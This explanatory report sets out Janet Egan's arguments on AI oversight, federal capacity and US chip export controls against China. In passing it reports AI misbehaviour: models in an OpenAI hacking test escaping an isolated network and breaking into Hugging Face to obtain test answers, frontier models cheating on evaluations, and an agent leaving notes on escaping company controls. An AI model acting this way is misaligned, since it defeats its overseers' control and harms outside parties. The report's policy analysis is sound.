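# Janet Egan's views on US–China AI competition and national security risk

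## Janet Egan's case that frontier AI is a national security matter

Janet Egan is a policy researcher who writes about artificial intelligence, the computing power behind it, and the rivalry between the United States and China over both. She previously worked in the Australian civil service, where she covered 5G security, foreign investment and critical infrastructure as a director in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. She also served on the prime minister's taskforce on critical technologies and was the first policy director of Australia's Office of Supply Chain Resilience. Her staff profile, *Janet Egan*, lists these posts on the website of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Washington think tank she later joined. In July 2026 she still signed her work as deputy director of CNAS's Technology and National Security Program, but the program's current staff list,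 *Technology & National Security*, names her as an adjunct senior fellow. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so her publications there express only her own and her co-authors' views.

In 2023 she and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies check the identity of customers who rent very large amounts of computing power. In March 2025 she and Cole Salvador compared AI with nuclear power in an essay for Just Security, a website on law and national security. In the passage that CNAS (2025) reprinted, they write that the world, including AI developers, still suffers from a shortage of nuclear electricity. Two longer reports from that year contain most of her argument. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has spent heavily on AI safety, funded *Global Compute and National Security* (July 2025). Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth, funded *Prepared,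 Not Paralyzed* (November 2025), which Egan wrote with Spencer Michaels and Caleb Withers. CNAS says it keeps sole editorial control, but both funders also support work on catastrophic risk. Her 2026 work includes a report on the chip shortage with James Sanders and Rory Madigan, and commentaries with Ruby Scanlon, including *U.S.-China AI Agreements Need Verification, Not Trust*.

Three terms help in following Egan's argument. Compute means the specialised chips, data centres and energy that developers use to train and run AI models. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a frontier model can be well behind a year later. A dual-use capability serves civilian purposes but can also cause serious harm. For example, a model that helps a vaccine researcher work out why a virus culture died can give the same help to someone who wants the virus for an attack.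 Compute matters because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, and because chips, unlike software, are physical goods that a government can count and stop at a border.

According to her Just Security author page, Janet Egan's research emphasizes policies that protect and promote the AI advantage of the United States and its allies. She thinks the federal government should manage AI's risks by learning about new capabilities sooner and changing its rules faster, without regulating heavily in advance. She also thinks the United States should deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, and supply compute to allies and partners under security conditions. These positions make little sense unless frontier AI is a national security matter and companies cannot handle the security side alone.

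### A public problem in private hands

Government laboratories built the first nuclear weapons and the Pentagon's research agency funded the early internet, but private companies built modern AI. Egan and colleagues put American private investment in AI at $109.1 billion for 2024, almost twelve times China's. They also estimate that the United States holds 74.4% of the world's compute, and that private owners hold nearly 94% of the US share. Spending has grown since, and *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), by Scanlon and Egan, cites a projection that leading American companies will spend more than $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. The people who understand the models best therefore work for companies, while the government is responsible for protecting the country. Egan and her co-authors call this "a public problem in private hands", and they give separate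 reasons for thinking this division is dangerous.

One argument is about incentives. A company that delays a model to add safeguards against bioweapons bears the cost of the delay, while most of the benefit goes to other people. By late 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had all published frameworks for handling dangerous capabilities, but no law required them to follow these frameworks, and compliance gets more expensive as once-theoretical capabilities become real. Egan and colleagues point to Google, which promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to report publicly on what its models can do. After releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company took three weeks to publish a brief model card and more than a month to publish fuller safety results.

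Being open about risks can also hurt a company. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model, when prompted to take initiative, would often try to contact police or journalists about serious misconduct by users. Critics attacked Anthropic, although later tests found similar behaviour in rival models whose makers had not disclosed it. Lawyers reportedly advised another developer not to work with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, for fear of liability and regulation.

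These are anecdotes, and some evidence points the other way. OpenAI and Anthropic gave early access to their models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, and to its British counterpart. Both companies reported in September 2025 that the testers had helped them find holes in their defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to drop its safeguards. Egan and colleagues concede that the voluntary arrangements had worked up to that point. The claim about incentives is therefore a forecast that cooperation will weaken as it becomes more burdensome and as competitors who skip it pull ahead. That seems plausible, but a few late documents are not enough to establish it.

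The argument from expertise is stronger, at least for nuclear weapons. A company can know how its model works without knowing whether the model's answers would help an enemy, and it cannot easily find out alone because much of the information it would need to check the answers against is secret. Since early 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that looks after the American nuclear stockpile, to assess its models for nuclear risks. The argument is weaker for biology, because two nonprofits, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, used the knowledge of working virologists to produce the virology test that Egan and her co-authors rely on.

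The US government has since adopted something close to her view on hacking. *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, describes an executive order under which a small group of national security officials will build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. They will also identify the models that meet a classified threshold.

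The last reason is about using AI, while the others are about guarding against it. Advanced models could change intelligence analysis, battlefield decisions and autonomous weapons, and China's policy of civil-military fusion is meant to move civilian breakthroughs directly into its armed forces. Egan and her colleagues argue that if American officials learn late what a new model can do, their own forces will adopt it late. This would be true even if AI posed no danger. It also calls for less government intervention than the rest of the argument, since companies want to sell to the military and so have good reason to show it what their models can do. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded leading AI companies contracts of $200 million. Egan and her colleagues do not really resolve some tension in asking the same government to buy AI eagerly and inspect it cautiously.

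### The evidence of 2025 and where it stands now

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* cites results from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting advanced virology experiments. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, outscored 43% of expert virologists, and OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% in 2025. In a survey, most virologists predicted that no model would surpass a top virology team until after 2030.

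Those percentages show how the model ranks against people, not the share of questions it answered correctly. The o3 model answered about 44% of the questions correctly, and the average expert about 22%, even though the experts were answering questions from their own specialities. The test is so hard that a model can beat nearly every expert and still get most of the questions wrong.

By November 2026 this kind of skill was available for download. In the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, is among the highest scorers on the text-only part of the virology test. Developers do train such models to refuse harmful requests, and Reflection, an American company, reports that its own Beam model refuses or deflects 88.9% of them, averaged over several categories of harm. But anyone who has the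 parameters can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Egan and colleagues had argued that the government should study frontier models for early warning, because cheaper, foreign and open-weight models can usually do the same things soon afterwards. That observation also weakens their slogan, because once a dangerous skill is in a file that anyone can copy, the problem is no longer confined to a few American companies, and good relations with those companies will not contain it.

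Their other main figure is the length of software tasks that models can complete. The numbers come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and give the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which is far from reliable. GPT-4, released in March 2023, managed tasks that take a person about five minutes, and GPT-5, released two and a half years later, managed tasks that take two hours and 17 minutes. The GPT-5 figure is now badly out of date, since the strongest models in late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

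Experts have also tended to underestimate AI progress. In 2022, forecasters and specialists estimated a 2.3% to 8.6% chance that an AI system would officially win gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, but a Google system did so. In July 2026, Scanlon and Egan mentioned that a model had settled a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years.

Olympiad medals and long coding tasks support Egan's argument that a government that waits for proof of harm will start its defences late if capabilities arrive years before specialists expect them. They provide little direct evidence of danger, but a case from October 2025 comes closer. Researchers at Microsoft used openly available protein-design tools to rewrite the sequences of controlled toxins such as ricin, and the altered versions got past the screening software that DNA-synthesis companies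 use to check orders. Microsoft worked with industry and government on patches, some of which were still incomplete that November.

### Test scores and laboratory work

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether a model's high score on a virology test means that a novice with the model can do virology. They ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory with 153 novices, who attempted tasks from dual-use synthetic biology. They fixed their analysis plan before they knew which participants had used AI, and independent adjudicators judged the results. The few earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer or covered only short tasks. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed the core set of tasks.

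The two kinds of evidence conflict less than they appear to, because they measure different things. In a benchmark, the model works alone on well-written questions with known answers. In a laboratory, a novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it accurately to the model, and recognise a bad answer. The novice then has to carry out a good answer by hand, over a long sequence of steps in which one contaminated dish can ruin the work. A model may be able to give an expert's answer that the novice never manages to get from it. Hong and colleagues make much the same point about what benchmarks leave out.

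The trial is only somewhat reassuring. If one novice in five succeeds without AI, a trial of 153 people, split evenly, has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to two in five and will usually miss a rise to three in ten. The result is therefore evidence against a dramatic effect, but it does not rule out a moderate one. The trial also tested only complete beginners. People with some laboratory training might get more out of the same model because they would know what to ask. The models in the trial are also now more than a year old.

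Anthropic has become more cautious about its newer models. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety report that accompanies a release), the company treats the model as reaching the lower of its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, which covers known kinds of weapon. A higher threshold covers novel kinds. This is a developer's judgement about how much protection a model needs, not a finding that novices can now make weapons. Nobody has published a trial of comparable size with models of this generation.

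How much evidence Egan's premise needs depends on the policy it is used to justify. A serious possibility of harm is enough to justify having officials look at new models early, and the benchmark results show that possibility. Restricting who may use a model, or delaying its release, has much greater downsides, and the public biological evidence for doing either is thin.

### Hacking, and the July 2026 incident

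The cyber evidence now extends beyond tests to real attacks. In 2025 Anthropic reported that people, including some with few technical skills, were using AI models to carry out sophisticated attacks. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems without human direction.

In Scanlon and Egan's reconstruction, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two frontier models, one of them unreleased, in an isolated environment without internet access. The models found previously unknown software flaws and used them to move across OpenAI's internal network until they reached a computer with an internet connection. They inferred that the answers to the test were on Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models and datasets, and got into that company's systems using stolen passwords and other previously unknown flaws. There they reached some internal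 datasets and service credentials. Hugging Face revoked the credentials, patched the flaws and told the police.

The damage was small, and the models were trying to get test answers. But the incident is better evidence of capability than any benchmark, because the network and the defences were real. The cheating was also part of a pattern. METR found that at least one in six of frontier models' successes on its hardest tasks involved cheating, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that every frontier model it tested cheated or tried to.

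The incident also changes the argument about private control of frontier AI, because Egan and colleagues assumed in 2025 that companies had knowledge the government lacked. On the available evidence, OpenAI did not know that its models had got out until about a week later, when Hugging Face described the break-in publicly, so it could not have told the government before then. Scanlon and Egan acknowledge this and cite Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, who points out that companies are under pressure to disclose incidents that hurt outsiders, while incidents inside their own systems can stay hidden. They also note that in early 2026 the models in use inside the companies were about two months ahead of the public ones, and that no government body oversaw these internal models.

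Mehta (2026) drew a similar lesson in *Out of Bounds*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, concluding that the break-in exposed deep flaws in both the companies' cybersecurity and the way regulators oversee AI. Neither argument depends on China, because an American company lost control of its own models on its own network, which would have been a security problem even without a foreign rival.

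## Government oversight that leaves room for innovation

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that over-restrictive rules would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". Egan and her colleagues share much of this worry in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, whose title reads like a reply to Vance. They think most early AI rules would rest on projections instead of evidence, and that heavy rules on American companies alone would leave Chinese ones free to catch up. But they do not want the government to wait for proof of harm.

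They propose improving the government before regulating the companies. Most of their nine recommendations are for federal agencies and Congress. They want the government to know what new models can do (which they call situational awareness), change its rules quickly (policy agility) and cope with accidents (incident response). AI developers would have almost no new duties at first. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already given agencies many of these jobs, but often without the money or legal powers to do them.

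### Knowing what the models can do

The main proposal is to make CAISI the lead agency for AI risk across the federal government. Other agencies would keep their own specialists in fields such as nuclear weapons and disease, and CAISI would supply the AI expertise. In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of American models with those of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. It found that DeepSeek's models were more expensive and more vulnerable to certain attacks, and that they tended to repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives.

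CAISI received $10–20 million in fiscal year 2025. Egan and colleagues propose $59.2 million a year: $34.2 million for 100 staff, $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for compute. They undersell their case by describing the total as less than half a percent of private investment in AI in 2024, since it is about 0.05 percent of the American figure. The budget assumes salaries of $190,000, close to the federal maximum, while OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI tests, was offering evaluators $200,000 to $370,000 plus equity. The staffing plan looks partly political. Ten of the 35 subject specialists would look for Communist Party influence in models, as many as would work on biology, although biological weapons take up far more of the argument.

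CAISI had still not received the money by July 2026. Scanlon and Egan, writing for CNAS, put its appropriations at roughly $10 million a year, against about $88 million for its British counterpart. Egan had defended the institute since early 2025, when the administration reportedly planned to dismantle it. In a TIME op-ed, Egan, Scharre and Chilukuri (2025) urged the administration to focus the institute's staff on the most critical national security risks instead. The administration did roughly that when it renamed the institute in June 2025, but kept it small. Federal News Network's October commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) still calls for rebuilding the government's expertise. The rest of Egan's plan depends on that expertise, since officials cannot react to a dangerous capability that nobody in government can recognise.

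Testers see only the models that a company hands over, so Egan and her co-authors also want Congress to protect employees who report dangers. General whistleblower law focuses on illegal acts, but a company can take serious risks with an AI model without breaking the law. In 2024, anonymous OpenAI employees told the Securities and Exchange Commission that their contracts made them give up whistleblower rewards and tell the company when they spoke to regulators. OpenAI released former employees from these terms after a public backlash. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report a failure to respond properly to "a substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security. The bill went to committee that month, and Congress had taken no further action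 by 1 November 2025.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face strengthened the case for such a law. Scanlon and Egan quote an OpenAI employee who told TIME that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company. They also cite a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how models could escape the company's controls. The public learned of both through the press, which is a poor way for a government to get early warning.

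### Changing the rules in time

A new federal rule typically takes two to three years, by which time few people would still use the models it describes. Egan and colleagues compare that timeline with the 180 days between President Trump's January 2025 order for an AI plan and the plan's delivery in July. In those 180 days, the length of the software tasks that models could complete nearly tripled.

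They propose a standing working group on AI and national security, led jointly by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council. It would resemble the Cyber Response Group, whose senior officials have met regularly since 2016, not just in emergencies. The new group would write policy playbooks for particular scenarios, setting out the government's powers and who needs to be told about a problem. It would also report to Congress every quarter, partly in secret if necessary, so that lawmakers would already understand the problem when an agency asked for new powers. Congress can act quickly when it wants to, as it did in March 2020, when the CARES Act, the main pandemic relief law, took slightly over a week to go from the start of negotiations to the president's signature.

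The playbooks would cost little to prepare and may be the most useful idea in Egan's co-written paper. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* surveys the emergency powers that could go into them, but few fit a case like the Hugging Face break-in, which began inside an American company. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers only emergencies that originate largely outside the United States. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can order urgent fixes within days, but only on federal civilian systems. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry, lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress had not renewed it a month later. Declaring a national emergency makes powers under more than 130 other statutes available, and one of them might have worked. Officials who had worked through such a scenario beforehand would know which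 one, or would have asked Congress for the missing power.

In June 2026 two American models went out of service for 18 days. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* welcomes a new executive order on how AI companies should work with the government, but calls the "Mythos–Fable debacle", apparently this shutdown, a setback to stable AI governance. A playbook could make such a shutdown shorter and less surprising by establishing in advance who may act and whom they must tell. It would still leave open how dangerous a model must be before anyone withdraws it, and Egan and colleagues offer no threshold.

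### Investigating accidents

Egan and her co-authors want AI companies to help update the federal playbooks for responding to cyberattacks, and to join a planned centre where operators of critical infrastructure would share information about AI threats. Government, companies and nonprofits would also rehearse emergencies together. The cybersecurity agency's joint programme with industry ran two such exercises in 2024. Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir took part in the first, and the programme used the lessons from the exercises in a guide to sharing information about AI incidents.

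The more ambitious proposal is an AI Security Review Board, which would investigate serious incidents and publish its findings. The Cyber Safety Review Board did this after Chinese state-backed hackers broke into US government email through Microsoft's cloud in 2023. Microsoft at first published the wrong cause for the breach. In its April 2024 report, the board blamed a series of avoidable errors and an inadequate security culture at the company. But the board had part-time members and no power to compel evidence, and it completed only three major investigations before the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. Egan's version would have full-time members and subpoena power, and would give cooperating companies some protection from liability.

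Subpoena power is an odd fit for a scheme that otherwise relies on goodwill. It suggests that Egan objects to compulsion when the evidence of harm is speculative, but much less once something has gone wrong. The Hugging Face break-in would have been an obvious first case for the board. At the end of July, OpenAI was still conducting its own review of the incident.

### Nuclear power, aviation and Europe

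Egan also argues that managing risk protects the AI industry. In *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment*, the March 2025 essay for Just Security, she and Salvador warn that one large AI disaster could turn the public against the technology and lead to harsh rules. More than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, but nearly two-thirds opposed it by 1984. The essay cites a statistical analysis that associates the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island with a 72% decline in reactor construction worldwide. After Chernobyl in 1986, countries were more than 90% less likely to build nuclear plants.

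Egan and colleagues later estimated the harm done by the backlash against nuclear power. If the world had run entirely on nuclear power in 2024, accidents and pollution would have killed about 5,300 people, while generating the same power from coal would have killed 4.4 million. Both scenarios are hypothetical, so the difference overstates the harm from the backlash, but the lost benefit was surely large.

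The comparison with AI holds in one important respect, because people judge an industry by its worst accident and one careless company can hurt all the others. It is weaker as an account of why nuclear power declined, since American utilities were already cancelling reactors before 1979 as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly. Three Mile Island is also an awkward example for Egan because public opinion turned against nuclear power even though the reactor's containment worked, nobody died, and the industry already had a federal regulator. The example supports preventing accidents, but it gives little reason to think that competent oversight will calm the public after one.

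*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* presents aviation as a more encouraging precedent. Early airline leaders asked for federal safety rules because the rules made people more willing to fly, and in 1958 the Federal Aviation Administration replaced fragmented oversight. In 1978 Congress abolished the board that controlled fares and routes but kept the safety rules, and flying became much cheaper. This is Egan's best answer to the fear that safety rules protect established companies, because it shows that a government can be strict about safety and still let newcomers compete.

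Egan and her co-authors concede that the analogy is imperfect because aircraft are specialised machines that fail in clear, observable ways, while AI is a general-purpose technology with more varied and speculative risks. They do not mention that the incentives also differ. Airlines gain directly from safer flying because most victims of a crash are their own customers, but the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model. Aviation regulators also approve an aircraft design before it carries passengers, so the precedent supports stronger duties than Egan asks for.

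Egan and colleagues use the European Union as a warning against too much regulation. European organisations produced just under a fifth of notable AI models in 2021 and 5.2% in 2024. Three of the 203 companies that reached a value of $1 billion in 2024 came from the EU. In one survey, more than half of European technology stakeholders said that the EU's privacy law and its AI Act had made it harder to start and grow companies. But the AI Act entered into force only in August 2024, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models began a year later, so it can explain little of the decline up to 2024. Egan and colleagues acknowledge that regulation alone does not determine competitiveness, and that higher American pay draws researchers away. The European record is a fair warning about many overlapping rules, which hit small firms hardest, but it is weaker evidence against a narrow duty on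 a handful of frontier developers. In July 2025, several large American developers signed the EU's code of practice, which requires model documentation and safety evaluations, although Meta refused and xAI signed only one chapter.

### Too much government, or too little

Opponents of new rules have a good case. Nobody knows which capabilities will matter most in two years, so a rule written now may well cover the wrong ones while imposing costs immediately. Small developers often cannot afford the compliance departments that large ones can, so the rules may end up protecting the companies that asked for them. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term "regulatory capture" to dismiss the proposals that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in November 2026.

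Egan agrees with the opponents about the open letter of early 2023, in which more than 1,000 technology leaders, including Elon Musk, called for a pause in training models beyond GPT-4. She and her co-authors say that a halt based on such early, speculative concerns would have deprived the United States of transformative breakthroughs. This seems too strong, because the letter asked for a pause of at least six months, which would more likely have delayed breakthroughs than prevented them. A pause that only Americans observed could have done more harm.

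She agrees with them less on state laws. By one count, which critics consider inflated, there were up to 700 AI-related state bills in 2024. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Egan and colleagues find some of this sensible, but think national security needs federal expertise and worry that a patchwork of state laws would burden startups. They also oppose broad federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, unless a real federal framework replaces the state laws. Without one, they think preemption would leave gaps in security and stop states from trying different approaches. Their position is reasonable, but California already required the kind of incident reporting that they were keeping as a later option for the country as a whole.

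Amodei wants much more oversight. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. It also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The argument for binding rules is that a company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, while a law that covers every company removes that disadvantage. A government also gains little from foreseeing a danger it cannot stop. Egan's reserve plan was for testing before deployment, but the July 2026 break-in began during OpenAI's own tests.

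However, blocking a training run means judging a model before it exists, when there is the least evidence about it. An agency with $10 million a year would do this badly, so even someone who prefers Amodei's powers should want Egan's investment in expertise first. Pacing also has greater drawbacks if Chinese developers ignore it. In *U.S.-China AI Agreements Need Verification, Not Trust*, Scanlon and Egan expected the Trump–Xi summit to disappoint the laboratory leaders who had called for coordinated pacing. Egan has not dismissed such agreements, and she discussed the technology for verifying them in *We Need AI Treaties. This Is How We Get Them* (2026), an episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention.

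### Whether companies will keep disclosing

Much of the disagreement is about whether companies will keep telling the government about their models when doing so hurts them. Egan and her co-authors predict that companies will share less as they compete with each other and with China. Even in 2025, not every company was as open as OpenAI and Anthropic. The model cards for Google's Gemini 2.5 and xAI's Grok 4 did not explicitly mention sharing information with the government. Egan and her co-authors therefore want officials to prepare a plan for mandatory reporting and testing in case the voluntary system proves inadequate.

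They never say what would count as inadequate. They refer to evidence that voluntary measures are breaking down, but name no event, number or deadline. This is a serious gap, because a company that stops disclosing problems is unlikely to say so. A workable trigger would have to be something officials can observe without the company's help, perhaps a refusal to give access before a release or a serious incident they first hear about from someone else.

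The second of these happened in July 2026, when Hugging Face described the break-in, apparently before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. Scanlon and Egan responded by calling for mandatory incident reporting, including for models that companies use only internally. They support the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran had introduced on 25 June, and want the White House to extend the oversight framework in Executive Order 14409 to powerful internal models. Egan was now asking for immediate adoption of a measure that *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* had held in reserve eight months earlier, though she still did not ask for a power to stop training. Companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed, so Scanlon and Egan also want them to report on their monitoring and internal security.

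The events of December 2026 were more encouraging for voluntary disclosure. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the two rivals announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, and kept the methods and the names of the algorithms secret. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. On 2 December, three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer standards. Egan wants early disclosure to provide this kind of lead time.

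The official who led the US cybersecurity agency from 2021 to 2025 also doubts that competition rules out cooperation. In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, the official recalls that fierce competitors shared sensitive threat information when the government brought them together for a clear purpose.

In December, Anthropic and OpenAI had found a weakness in other people's systems, and reporting it made them look capable and responsible. In July, OpenAI had lost control of its own models, and reporting that meant embarrassment and possible legal trouble. These two cases suggest, but don't prove, that companies will voluntarily disclose their models' capabilities more readily than their own failures. If so, the case for mandatory reporting is strongest for accidents. That requirement would also put little burden on a careful startup, which would have few accidents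 to report.

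## Denying China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment

Egan asks little of American AI developers at first, but would restrict their Chinese rivals immediately. She wants the United States and its allies to stop selling China the best AI chips and the machines that make them. American governments have restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China since 2019 and of AI chips since 2022, though the current administration has changed its chip policy several times.

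### Seven years of export controls

In 2019 the first Trump administration persuaded the Netherlands to keep the Dutch company ASML from selling its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to China. These machines print the finest circuit patterns on chips, and only ASML could build them. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and of more chipmaking equipment. Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, then made versions for China that fell just below the limits. The government took a year to close this loophole. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) puts Nvidia's revenue from China in that year at more than $9 billion. In December 2024 new rules restricted 24 types of chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. The AI Diffusion Framework followed in January 2025,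 but the second Trump administration dropped it in May.

That administration's policy on chips for China has been harder to follow. In April 2025 it blocked the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, then reversed the decision in July. According to Semafor's *Debatable* (2025), the White House argued that withholding the chip could help China leap ahead. In August the president agreed to let Nvidia and its competitor AMD sell such chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue.

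In December 2025 the administration agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200. A rule of 13 January 2026 set the terms, and a proclamation the next day put a 25% tariff on the chips. On *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal website Lawfare, Peter Harrell, a former Biden White House official, had raised a legal problem with the 15% deal (Rozenshtein, Egan and colleagues, 2025). A 2018 law forbids the Commerce Department to charge for export licences, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The tariff avoids this problem. Under the new rule, H200s from the factory in Taiwan pass through an American testing laboratory on their way to China, so the government can collect its share as an import tax.

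China was then reluctant to let the chips in. Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reported that a US commerce official told Congress in July 2026 that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that a limited number were arriving under licences that Beijing granted one by one. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the latest quarter and had stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

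These figures are hard to reconcile. Spread over 600,000 chips, $2.4 billion comes to $4,000 each, while Chinese buyers had paid about $50,000 each for smuggled H100s, an older Nvidia chip. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the sales or the count is wrong.

Two days after Nvidia's announcement, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, tightened a different part of them. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

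### Why Egan chose compute

Egan favours compute as a lever because governments can control physical chips more easily than algorithms and data, which people can copy. Know-how also spreads through published papers and conversations, while advanced chips come from very few suppliers. In 2025 Nvidia had about 90% of the market for AI processors in data centres, the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90% of the most advanced chips, and ASML had a monopoly on EUV machines. Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

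Two growth rates in Egan's report show what chip controls can achieve. Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of ability about every eight months, so the requirement falls to about one eighth over two years. Meanwhile, the compute that developers put into notable new models doubles about every five and a half months, growing roughly twentyfold over the same period.

Suppose that training today's best model takes 100 units of compute. In two years, a developer could match that model with about 12 units, but training a new frontier model would take about 2,000. A country that still had only 100 units could train today's best model eight times, but would have only a twentieth of the compute needed to train a frontier model.

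Controls therefore cannot keep a particular dangerous ability out of China for long, but they can make it harder for China to get new abilities first, and they limit how many copies of a model China can run. Egan thinks this kind of lead is self-reinforcing, because developers with more compute can run more experiments and use their best models to build the next ones.

### The argument over selling chips

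On the podcast, Egan disputed the idea that the H20 was an old chip that the United States could safely sell. Nvidia had limited its processing speed to comply with export controls but had given it a lot of fast memory, which suits reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering. China could not make an equivalent chip, partly because export controls also covered the memory. Chips that are good at running models also help to build new ones, since developers use existing models to produce training data and test ideas. Egan also worried about allies, because Washington had asked the Netherlands and Japan to give up sales to China for the sake of security and was now taking a share of Nvidia's revenue from its sales there.

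She proposed instead letting Chinese companies rent chips in data centres owned by trusted American firms, perhaps up to a limit. Washington could cut them off if relations worsened. The November 2026 rule requires licences for much the same business. The rule is compatible with her proposal if the government grants licences for modest amounts, but would block it if the government refuses them all.

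Egan and James Sanders examined the H200 decision in CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026). The rule caps exports of each chip at half of what American customers have bought. Egan and Sanders estimated that Americans had bought the equivalent of about 1.8 million H200s, which would let China buy about 890,000. They expected Chinese factories to make the equivalent of 390,000 in 2026, the average of two widely differing outside estimates. The exports would have provided nearly as much compute as OpenAI was using in late 2025.

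Egan thought the rule's safeguards were weak. Exporters must certify that military users will not get access, but they rely on Chinese cloud companies to screen customers, and Chinese law requires those companies to help the security services. She told TaiwanPlus that preventing military use was "virtually impossible" (CNAS, *Selling H200s to China Erodes Main U.S. Advantage*, 2026).

The cap would have let a large number of chips into China, but Beijing kept most of them out. American safeguards had little to do with the shortfall. In January, Egan and Sanders had noticed that Chinese customs officers were turning H200s away, and suggested that Beijing might be protecting demand for domestic chips while keeping its options open.

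The main argument for selling chips to China is that its developers will become "addicted" to American technology. Nvidia's chips come with CUDA, a software platform that the company has refined for nearly two decades, and programmers who know CUDA are reluctant to leave it. Egan responded in a September 2025 Just Security essay, *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*. She accepts that CUDA creates some dependence, but compares a chip to a generator, whose maker has no control over it after the sale, whereas a power company can raise its prices or cut off a customer. She adds that Google and Anthropic both started on Nvidia chips and moved most of their work to other kinds without any government telling them to.

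The American examples prove less than she suggests, because Google and Anthropic had excellent alternatives from Google and Amazon, while Chinese developers would have to move to weaker chips. DeepSeek reportedly tried Huawei's chips and had trouble with them. But the events of 2026 support her conclusion. The Chinese government left hundreds of thousands of H200s in a warehouse, which shows that it does not intend to let its companies become dependent on them. The companies may feel differently, and Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes an open debate in China over whether to buy H200s for speed or refuse them for independence.

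### Controlling the machines

Egan increasingly stresses chipmaking equipment. Chips become obsolete within a few years, so China has to replace whatever it buys or smuggles, whereas a well-maintained lithography machine can make chips for decades. A ban on chip sales therefore limits China's current compute, while a ban on machines limits the chips it can make for years afterwards. An equipment ban works slowly, though, because the machines already in China keep running.

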